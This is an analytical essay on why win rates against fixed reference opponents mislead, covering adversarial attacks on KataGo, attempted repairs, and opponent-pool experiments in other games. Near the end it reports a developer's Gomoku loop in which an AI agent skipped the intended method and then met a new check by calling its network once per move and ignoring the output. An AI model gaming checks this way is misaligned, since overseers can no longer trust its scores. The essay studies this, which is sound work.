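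The training took about 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of this went to running KataGo's own search during the practice games. The difference is larger when measured in games, with about 1 million for the attack and 57 million for KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary had already reached a 94% win rate against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, using 7.6% of KataGo's training compute. These figures cover only the adversaries' training, so the whole project, including earlier experiments, must have used more. However, 15,881 GPU-days is a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute, so the percentages are, if anything, too high.

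### Other programs and human attackers

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues tested the same adversary, without further training, against two of them. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it was planning for the wrong opponent. These win rates are higher than the best humans could expect against these programs, but far below the adversary's 97% against KataGo. Anyone who had tested it against Leela Zero would have seen at once that something was wrong.

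People were better at carrying the attack over to other programs. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to form and capture rings without a computer's help. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the online server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was too far behind elsewhere.

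Pelrine then beat JBXKata005 after giving it a handicap of nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which share the weakness even though different teams developed them. Adding a second reference opponent would have caught Wang and colleagues' adversary, because its play was tuned so closely to KataGo. But it might not catch a candidate that had learned the general form of the attack that Pelrine uses.

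### Why the adversary is not a strong player

Tony Wang beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games, and the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. To test the cyclic adversary against more people, the team also put it on KGS for a month, where the public played more than 2,300 games against it. It ranked at about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played people. It might have won a few more games with a better model of its opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many, given how poorly the adversaries did against other versions of KataGo. I find this persuasive, because a strong player can beat a novice without knowing who the opponent is.

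Results against older KataGo networks show the same thing. A strong player should do better against weaker opponents. The passing adversary won 99.9% of games against the newest network, but at the end of its training it won only about 22% against the network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Early versions of KataGo have different weaknesses, so the adversary had to beat them in different ways. Extra search also didn't help the cyclic adversary as it helps most Go programs. It did best between 128 and 600 visits, which suggests that it was relying on a set plan against a known opponent.

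So there is a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any novice, and a novice beats the adversary. Each player wins nearly every game against the next, which makes this cycle much more lopsided than the 70% cycle among A, B and C.

A rating based only on the adversary's games against KataGo would be far too high. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is more than 600 points above the top-ranked human even at 512 visits. The adversary would therefore be rated more than 1,200 points above the top-ranked human, although it plays like a beginner.

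### Does this refute the spinning-top hypothesis?

A cycle that contains a superhuman program is surprising if cycles shrink as players approach perfect play. Wang and colleagues take this hypothesis to imply that comparisons involving a player as capable as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and present their results as evidence against that.

The conflict is sharpest with a simplified version of the hypothesis that Czarnecki and colleagues use to study training. It sorts every strategy in a game into layers, so that each strategy beats everything in lower layers and cycles occur only within a layer. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. None of them can be in a lower layer than the player it beats, so all three must share a layer. Anyone else who beats the adversary and loses to KataGo belongs there too. That includes nearly everyone from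 a competent beginner to the world champion, so being in this layer indicates almost nothing about a player's skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis is about the strategies that people and training normally produce. They expected real games to fit the shape only approximately. Their warning about learning algorithms already cited both the exploits human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and the agents DeepMind trained to exploit AlphaStar.

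The history of KataGo supports this reply. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Sanjaya and colleagues and Li and colleagues analysed human games, which are also unlikely to show such a cycle because players on chess sites don't practise for a million games against one frozen opponent.

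I think the reply successfully defends the hypothesis. The adversary is a poor player, so its wins don't show that good players who are trying to play well often form cycles. But a hypothesis limited to such players can't assure a researcher that win rates against KataGo are hard to game, because a loop that keeps whatever raises its win rate against KataGo is much closer to Wang and colleagues' training than to ordinary play.

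Pelrine's games are harder to dismiss because he is a good player. He beats KataGo, KataGo beats the top professionals, and they would presumably beat him. Every player in that cycle is strong, and the exploit is now public, so it is one of the strategies people actually play.

This result is still consistent with the hypothesis if KataGo is far from perfect play, in the part of the spinning top where cycles are common. "Superhuman" means only that a program beats people, who may themselves be far from perfect play. But a researcher choosing a reference opponent has no way to measure a program's distance from perfect play comparable to measuring how much stronger it is than humans.

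## Can the reference opponent be repaired?

If training can remove the weakness behind the cyclic attack, a researcher could keep KataGo as the reference opponent and trust win rates against it again. David Wu, KataGo's developer, started such training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested his defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and beat all three with newly trained adversaries.

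Tseng's group, which includes several of the people behind the original attack, chose Go because it ought to be an easy case. Go programs already play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Once someone has explained the cyclic attack, a player can easily stop it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng's group wanted a program that avoids blunders a human could easily correct, and that nobody can reliably beat with an adversary trained with little compute.

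They judged each defence mainly by training new adversaries against it, using the original attack's method. Replaying the old adversary would have taken less compute but would only have shown that the victim could now handle that adversary.

### Training on hand-written positions

Wu's defence starts a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack is under way, so KataGo plays out the fight from both sides and learns how it ends. The share was 0.08% at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more such positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

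Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of December 2023, which had received a year of this training. One of their adversaries found a weakness unrelated to rings. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, to stop players from capturing back and forth forever. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. After the adversary takes them, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but superko forbids the move, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

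This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and took about 6% as much compute to train as the victim. The blunder is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves those rules forbid. Older KataGo networks rarely lost to this adversary, but Wu found that they misjudged the same positions, so they seem to have had the weakness all along without their results against the adversary revealing it.

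Another adversary used the ring attack again and won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, down from 91%, and the ring attack won 3%, down from 65%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from an adversary that Wang and colleagues had already trained, so the extra training took only 293 GPU-days, under 1% of the 41,511 they estimate for training the victim. The win rate was still rising when they stopped.

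Training the gift adversary also exposed a scoring problem that a research loop could exploit. Games were stopped after 900 moves and scored as the board stood, and the adversary learned to reach that limit by prolonging fights over repeated captures. A player could win this way by stalling in a position that counts as a win now but would be a loss if the game continued. Counting unfinished games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and penalizing them more heavily than any ordinary loss cut it to zero.

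### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already found. To look for new ones automatically, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a frozen adversary until its win rate levelled off, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it, and repeated this for nine rounds. When KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.

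Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it could beat the earlier adversaries too. The nine defence phases took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attacks.

The final version was still vulnerable. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, and its training used less than 5% of the compute used to train the final version and that version's adversaries.

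The fresh adversary also captures a ring, but in an unusual way. It leaves many of its own stones one move from capture, then threatens to cut the ring where two pairs of stones connect. KataGo protects the connection, which fills the ring's last liberty. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones instead.

A different adversary passed for its first few moves and won 91% of games at 512 visits. When it played Black, this strategy relied on a KataGo setting that discourages passing. With the setting off, KataGo could pass in reply and win immediately on White's compensation points. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced another ring attack.

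The adversaries' rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. A person who can stop one of them can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation nearly from scratch.

### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the fault might come from KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer of such a network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so the network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule may fail on large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lets distant parts of the board exchange information within a single layer.

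Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer to play Go by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A ring adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The extra training took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the victim. But the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had no training against the transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, when a player that weak should win almost none.

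This rules out convolution as a necessary cause, though a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. Tseng and colleagues also mention ResTNet, another group's hybrid of the two designs. It evaluated a set of cyclic positions more accurately than a purely convolutional network did, but still made mistakes. Those positions came from the original attack, so they are an easier test than an adversary trained against the hybrid.

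The remaining possible causes are self-play and deep learning in general. In self-play, KataGo only faces opponents that choose moves the way it does, and they rarely build rings. Wu's account in Go Magic fits this explanation. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Players usually judge an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. People also misjudge these eyes until someone explains the exception, but a network trained on few rings keeps applying the usual rule.

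### What success against an old attack predicts

The defended programs looked secure when they faced the attacks they had trained on. The percentages below are the adversaries' win rates.

| Victim | Attack it had trained on | Next attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits |

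A researcher who saw only the middle column would conclude that each defence had worked. A program that trains against a fixed adversary is in the same position as a candidate that trains against a fixed reference opponent. The program's win rate did not predict the next result in any of these three cases.

A failed attack is also poor evidence of safety. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims, which made those versions of KataGo look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those versions, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably settled on mediocre strategies, and two of them had trained only briefly. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high visits.

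Repair can also make the opponent weaker. After nine rounds, the repaired KataGo lost 66% of games to the undefended original when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. This creates another cycle, in which the original beats the repaired version, which beats the old adversary, which beats the original. Wu's much lighter training avoided such a loss of strength, and the May 2024 network is stronger than its December predecessor.

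Even a perfect repair creates a new opponent, and the old candidates have to play it before anyone can compare them with new ones. Keeping the old version preserves the comparison but gives the research loop unlimited time to find the next weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while the adversary is still learning. That might produce a more robust Go program, but the program would no longer be a fixed reference.

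### What the defences did improve

Attacks came to require more compute in absolute terms. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, compared with 2,223 for the original, and it won less often. The compute used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so the attack still took close to 10% as much compute as KataGo's training. (The original attack comes out at 10% here rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's compute than Wang and colleagues did.) An attacker who already has an older adversary needs much less additional compute.

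At low visits, the defences may not have increased the compute needed to train a successful adversary at all. The fresh adversary in the nine-round experiment was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, fewer than the original adversary needed to learn to beat an undefended KataGo.

The gain was clearer at high visits. KataGo's training site estimates that each doubling of speed adds around 150 to 250 Elo points, which allows a rough comparison between the adversaries and ordinary players. Visits double four times between 4,096 and 65,536, so an ordinary opponent should fall behind by another 600 to 1,000 points. The last column applies this drop to each adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits.

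| Adversary | Win rate at fewer visits | Win rate at more visits | Expected for an ordinary player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ring, against May 2024 network | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 1–9% |
| Ring, against December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 1–6% |
| Ninth adversary, against final victim | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 0–4% |
| Exposed stones, against final victim | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5–24% |
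| Opening passes, against final victim | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 12–43% |

As the victim searches more, the win rates of the bottom two attacks fall at least as fast as an ordinary player's would, so search is a good defence against them. The win rates of the top three stay far higher than expected. The expected figures for these three are probably too low, because KataGo's estimate comes from games at hundreds of visits, and each doubling tends to add less strength at tens of thousands. But Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern without using that estimate. They played each victim against a copy of itself with fixed search, and as the victim's visits rose, the strongest adversaries kept winning more often than the copy did.

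More search also takes the evaluator more time. Wang and colleagues put ten million visits at more than an hour per move, which implies at least 24 seconds per move for 65,536. If KataGo makes 125 moves a game, its side of a 104-game match would take about 85 hours on one good consumer machine, compared with 5 hours at 4,096 visits. The 2,500 games needed to confirm a two-point improvement would take about 85 days instead of 5. The evaluator has to spend this time on every candidate, while the attacker can train against an opponent that searches much less. None of the adversaries in the table trained against more than 1,024 visits, yet three still won often at 65,536.

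### KataGo's current networks

There appears to be no published attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024. This may be more because few people have tried than because the networks lack weaknesses. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their modified version of the program could not run it without further engineering.

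In an interview on the *All Things Go* podcast, which Go Magic adapted as an article, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and the state of neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for hand-written examples to cover. His assessment may predate the latest networks, which use transformers. The first KataGo version to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run switched to them soon afterwards.

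Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the switch removes the weakness, but it doesn't show that the weakness remains. Their transformer was much weaker than KataGo's and had no special training on rings, while KataGo has had years of it. Settling the question would require training a new adversary against the new networks.

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by playing like a fool, even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 凤凰网, 2026). This resembles Pelrine's games, but the news report names no current program or version, so it is weak evidence about KataGo today.

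Networks from outside the main training run need separate checks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that FD3, a network that competitive users tuned privately in 2024, may lack later fixes for blind spots. It also lists a small network apparently optimised to beat superhuman opponents head to head, and warns that it may play badly when behind or in unfamiliar positions. AutoGo's reference opponent also came from outside contributors, an independent developer and the company ZhiziGo, and KataGo added it to its networks page in April 2026. No published test seems to show how well it plays against a ring attack.

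## What happens when players are optimised against fixed opponents?

The people who attacked KataGo wanted to beat it by any legal means, but someone running a research loop usually wants a better player and uses the fixed opponent only to measure progress. Experiments in several other games test whether this more ordinary kind of optimisation produces players that also do well against new opponents.

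### One target in Core War

In Core War, a game from 1984, programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. Players call the programs warriors and write them in Redcode, a simple assembly language. The memory is a loop of typically 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code. A warrior's process dies if it runs an instruction called DAT, so a common strategy is to scatter DATs through the memory. Other warriors copy themselves to many places, or search for the opponent before attacking.

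Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. The model receives a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and proposes a change that might improve it. The simulator then runs the new version in battle. In a battle of N warriors that lasts T steps, warrior *i* scores

F_i = Σ_t (N/T) · A_i(t) / Σ_j A_j(t)

where A_i(t) is 1 if the warrior is still running at step *t* and 0 if it is not. The warriors still running at each step share a fixed reward, so it pays both to survive and to eliminate others. A warrior that crashes its only opponent halfway through scores 1.5 to the opponent's 0.5, and if both survive to the end they score 1 each.

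A search that keeps only the best warrior found so far tends to get stuck. Kumar and colleagues instead sorted warriors into a grid, by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and kept the best one in each cell. They made each new warrior by modifying one drawn at random from the grid. The search did noticeably worse when they reduced the grid to a single cell.

In their first experiment, they ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors, which never changed. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors. The figure for the whole group was much higher, with 283 of the 294 human warriors (96.3%) beaten or tied by at least one evolved warrior, because a group that large gets many chances at each opponent.

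That is worse than a typical human warrior would do. When one human warrior loses to another, the other wins, so on average human warriors beat or tie at least half of the others. The search had produced programs that were suited to their targets but weak in general.

Some of the improvement probably carried over to other opponents. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human ones, not counting ties. A warrior has to run properly before it can beat anyone, so improvement there helps against every opponent.

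### A growing history of opponents

Kumar and colleagues then let the target change. Starting from a human warrior, they evolved a second warrior to beat it, then a third to beat the earlier ones, and so on. In round *t* the search looks for

w_t = argmax_w E[F(w; w_{t−K}, …, w_{t−1})]

where K is the number of previous champions that the new warrior must face. All of them fight in the same memory at once. The experiment used 96 human warriors as starting points and history lengths from 1 to 10.

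To measure general strength, Kumar and colleagues matched each champion one on one with 317 human-written warriors it had not met in training. The average share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds at every history length. One champion, which they chose as an example of a strong warrior, beat 80% of the 317 and beat or tied 85%.

With K = 1, each new warrior has to beat only the last champion. This procedure led from B to A to C and back to B in the earlier example, and it produced many cycles in Core War. Lengthening the history from one champion to ten cut the number of three-way cycles by 77%. Average strength still rose with K = 1 despite the cycles, so changing the opponent seems to help even when the search considers only one at a time.

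The comparison between fixed and growing targets is not quite fair. Each round against growing targets starts from the previous champions, so a late champion comes from far more search than a warrior in the static experiment, and some of its greater strength may be due to the extra search. Running a static search of the same total length would separate the two effects.

Champions from independent runs also became more alike in which human warriors they did well against, although their code stayed as varied as before. This is what the spinning-top hypothesis would predict if there are fewer ways to be good at Core War than to be mediocre. The effect is weak, though, and shows up only when many runs are combined.

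### More games against outsiders

The opponents in a growing history all come from one lineage, apart from the human warrior at the start. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested the effect of keeping opponents from outside the lineage in the training pool, using a two-player version of Exploding Kittens. Players take turns drawing from a deck that contains one Exploding Kitten, and whoever draws it without a Defuse card loses. Other cards let them skip a draw, look at the top of the deck or pass extra turns to the opponent.

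Each agent trained for 1.25 million games against a pool of frozen players. The pool began with fixed opponents, and a snapshot of the agent was added every 10,000 games, so snapshots made up a growing share of the pool. Two of the five training recipes, A and A-plus, differed in only one setting. A chose opponents from the whole pool, while A-plus reserved at least 40% of its choices for the 30 fixed opponents. By the end of training, A-plus was playing 58–60% of its games against fixed opponents. A third recipe, B-grpo, used 26 fixed opponents that were all versions of a single learning algorithm, and played about 30% of its final games against them.

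Ananda Kumar then tested the 20 strongest agents against four opponents from outside the league: a player that moves at random, a bot with hand-written rules, and the language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The 20 agents also played each other in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair.

| Recipe | Agents | Win rate against language models | Against random player | Against rule-based bot | Average playoff rank |
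|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

A-plus came first of the five recipes against all four outsiders but finished near the bottom of the playoff. Ananda Kumar attributes this to what the agents practise against. An agent that mostly plays its own snapshots learns to beat strong players that play as it does, like those in the playoff, while one that keeps facing varied fixed opponents learns to cope with unfamiliar play. On this account, fixed opponents made the agents more robust but somewhat weaker against their peers.

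The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. A and A-plus trained against a pool that included the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models were new to A and A-plus. The playoff champion, a B-grpo agent, is a useful comparison because its league contained neither the random player nor the bot. A-plus's win rate against each of those two was nearly 5 percentage points higher than the champion's. Against the language models, the champion's win rate was 92.2%, statistically level with A-plus's. So an agent could win the playoff without being any worse against the language models, and A-plus's clearest advantage over the champion was against players it had trained against.

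The playoff rank is also hard to interpret because nine of the 20 agents are checkpoints from one B-grpo run, so an agent's rank depends heavily on how it does against those checkpoints. The margins were small because luck matters a lot in this game, and even the undefeated champion won only 54.5% of its games. Ananda Kumar did each training run only once, with the same random seed, and did not try other minimum shares of fixed opponents. The comparison between A and A-plus still supports the explanation, because A-plus did clearly better against the language models with only one setting changed.

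The league also had real cycles. In the larger tournament that selected the 20 agents, 15% of the trios among them formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. In 26 of the 190 pairings, the lower-rated agent won by more than chance would easily explain. Chance alone would produce about five such upsets even if every pair were evenly matched. An agent's playoff rank was almost uncorrelated with its rank against the language models (−0.12).

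### Good results that hid weaknesses

Players can do well against everyone they meet and still be easy to beat, especially if their opponents share their habits. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition had the same basic design. Each solved a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes, and then translated the solution back to the full game. The matches among them were close, with every one decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

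Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated how much a best response could win from such programs. Their attacker has a copy of the program, so it knows how likely the program is to take each action with each hand. From the program's bets it works out the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands, then picks the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody bets again. Suppose that the pot holds 10 chips, a call costs 5, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. The call is then worth

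0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 chip

which is better than folding for nothing.

This short-sighted attacker won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every competition program tested, over a hundred times the margins in the competition. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the two forced bets. The programs tested included Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016, but not the winner. Slumbot had beaten Act1 but was more exploitable.

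A program that told every hand apart seemed much safer at first. An attacker that could choose from only a few bet sizes lost about half a big blind per hand against it. With 56 options, the attacker won 2.4 big blinds per hand, because the program had solved the game only for those few sizes.

None of these poker programs had trained to beat a particular rival, so they show the limits of testing among similar players more than the effects of over-specialising. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) show those effects in *FightLadder*. They trained a Street Fighter agent solely against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then froze the agent and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter won 99% of the time.

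More varied training helped only a little. Li, Ding and colleagues took an agent of this kind and trained it further with several forms of self-play and with populations of agents. Exploiters still won 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the method and the side of the screen. People also beat these agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and adding well-timed low kicks. In the final ratings, the built-in opponent ranked above most of the agents, which suggests that the extra training made them lose some of their original skill.

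### AlphaStar's exploiters

Losing old skills is a familiar problem in self-play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as an agent "chasing its tail", because it can keep beating its latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind found that even training against a mixture of all past versions was not enough to produce a strong player of the war game StarCraft II, so it added agents trained to expose the weaknesses of others.

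Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained three kinds of agent side by side in a league. Main agents trained to beat every player, main exploiters trained only against the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Frozen copies of all three kinds were regularly added to the league as opponents. An exploiter's copy was added after the exploiter had won more than 70% of games against its targets, or after a time limit, and the exploiter often then restarted from a network trained on human games. In 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 players.

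Main agents chose many of their opponents by difficulty. If *x* is an agent's win rate against an opponent, it plays that opponent with a probability proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

With p = 2, an agent plays 25 times as often against an opponent it beats half the time as against one it beats 90% of the time. Without this weighting, an agent that maximised its average score over 900 opponents would lower that score very little by ignoring an exploit that only one of them used.

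In smaller experiments on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test agents and scored how well each league as a whole performed against the others. With main agents only, the rating was 1540 and the league score was 6%. Adding main exploiters raised these to 1693 and 35%, and adding league exploiters as well raised them to 1824 and 62%.

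The same experiments show that methods with similar ratings against fixed test agents can perform very differently against their own earlier versions. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of a method that also played past versions. But self-play's worst win rate against its earlier versions averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other method.

The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played anonymously, so its opponents could not study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the ranking does not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters with specific goals find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters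 did, which suggests that the original league missed some.

### Coding agents against fixed programs

All these players learned through millions of automatic updates or small edits. An AI agent in a research loop works more like a programmer, reading results and rewriting code. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested language models at this kind of work in six games, including Core War and poker. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its program. The program then plays against the opponent's program, and the model receives the logs before the next round.

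Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of eight models when they competed with one another, but it won no rounds against a bot written by a human expert. That result covers only one strong opponent, and the models date from 2025, so it is a poor guide to how current models would do. Yang and colleagues later had models climb ladders of human programs, ordered from weakest to strongest, in Core War and in RobotRumble, a contest between teams of simulated robots. A model plays seven rounds against each program and moves up if it wins the last round and enough of the others. It keeps the same code throughout, and the climb ends the first time it fails to move up.

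The table compares the models' ratings against each other with the highest-ranked human program that each one beat in its best climb.

| Model | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

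For these four models, the two sets of rankings are close to opposite, although Yang and colleagues call them broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed almost to the top of the ladder, while the highest-rated model stopped more than 50 places below it. Some of this may be luck, since the comparison covers only four models and uses the best of five climbs for each. Breaking its own program even once also sharply worsens a model's ladder result. Still, skill at adapting code to a series of unchanging opponents looks different from skill against rivals that are also adapting.

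A high place on the ladder is also weaker evidence of playing strength than it seems. GPT-5 mini adjusted its program to one opponent after another before the program beat the 260th human program. The final version doesn't have to beat the earlier opponents again to keep its score, and Street Fighter and StarCraft show that a player can easily lose the ability to beat them.

### When gains carry over

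The variety of the opponents matters more than their number. AlphaStar's league improved when it gained players that looked for different kinds of weakness, and A-plus did better against language models after more games against 30 fixed players of several types. The top poker programs could play each other indefinitely without the results showing how exploitable they were, because they all simplified the game in similar ways.

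A candidate's results overstate its general strength if it has trained against the opponents that test it, as the static Core War runs show most clearly. Kumar and colleagues could measure real progress in the later runs because the search did not use the 317 human warriors.

In a research loop, selection counts as training in this sense. GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to its warriors from the code alone, without seeing how their battles went, and the search kept whatever scored better. That was enough to produce warriors that did well against one target but lost to most others. A loop that keeps candidates because they beat KataGo is therefore training against KataGo, even if no network learns from the games and the agent never looks for a weakness.

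## What do AI research agents do when given a win rate to raise?

The search that evolved Core War warriors could change only the warriors. An AI agent that can edit a whole project has more ways to raise its score, including some that nobody intended. AutoGo provides little evidence about this, because its agents mostly worked on smaller targets under a human's direction. In 2026 a software developer tested it more directly with Gomoku, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and the first to get five in a row wins.

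The developer built an automated research loop in which the agent had to supply two functions, one to train a neural network by self-play in at most 300 seconds and one to choose moves with a search guided by that network. The score combined the program's win rates against three fixed opponents: a player that moves at random (R), a greedy player (G) and a conventional search program that looks four moves ahead (C).

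score = 0.1 R + 0.2 G + 0.7 C

The agent could read the rules of the game but could not see the opponents or the scoring code.

On its second attempt, the agent scored 99.3% without any learning. It had written a conventional search program, which tries out moves and replies as chess programs did for decades. The training function saved an untrained network and finished in 0.0 seconds, and the program ignored the network during play. When the agent then tried to add a working network, the program crashed, so the loop kept the pure search.

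The wins were real, and there is no sign of an exploit. Even if the program beat the two weaker opponents every time, a score of 99.3% means that it also won 99% of its games against the strongest one. Conventional search plays Gomoku well, and the program would probably have beaten other opponents too, so a wider pool would only have confirmed the result. But by using conventional search, the agent had bypassed the intended method. Jang's case for Go depends on the game having no shortcuts, and Gomoku has one, at least against opponents of this strength.

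The developer then changed the scoring code to give zero to any program that trained for less than 30 seconds or never called its network. The agent responded by calling the network once per move and ignoring the output. The developer had also told it in the prompt to use the network, but that had not helped. The agent began to use the network properly only when the developer required many more calls, and even that check counts calls without testing whether they affect the move.

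With real training, the first working version scored 11.3%, and the score peaked at 26.7% on the tenth of 16 attempts. A program that always beats the two weaker opponents and always loses to the strongest scores 30%, so the trained program probably won few or no games against the strongest. According to the developer, 300 seconds of training cannot produce a network that outplays competent search. If so, real training could not have come close to the shortcut's score, and any loop that kept the higher-scoring version would have abandoned the intended method.

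The win rate could also be misleadingly low. In about half of its rewrites of the guided search, the agent made a sign error that caused the search to prefer losing positions. Programs with this bug won no games, so someone who saw only the score might have concluded that guided search was a bad method.

This evidence comes from one person's report of two short runs with an unnamed model, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Hiding the opponents and the scoring code makes tampering harder, but the runs show that it doesn't ensure an agent follows the intended method.

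### Leaving the method open

One way to avoid this problem is to let the agent use any method. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, a raw interface to it and an empty file. Each agent had to write a program that could play without calling a language model, and nobody told the agents how long to work. Huang and Xiao then tested the finished programs, and thousands of earlier versions, on maps and random seeds that the agents had not seen.

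In StarCraft II, the opponents were the game's built-in players, which have ten difficulty levels. At the top levels, the computer cheats by using advantages that its opponent lacks. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs for the highest level, which won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games. Claude Fable 5's programs for that level won none. In Civilization, where players build rival empires, each of Astra's three programs won all 16 games on the hardest setting that Huang and Xiao tried.

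In an unpublished dungeon game, agents that could experiment by playing during development wrote programs that succeeded 10 to 78 percentage points more often than those of agents that couldn't play. So agents can do useful empirical work when their only goal is to win.

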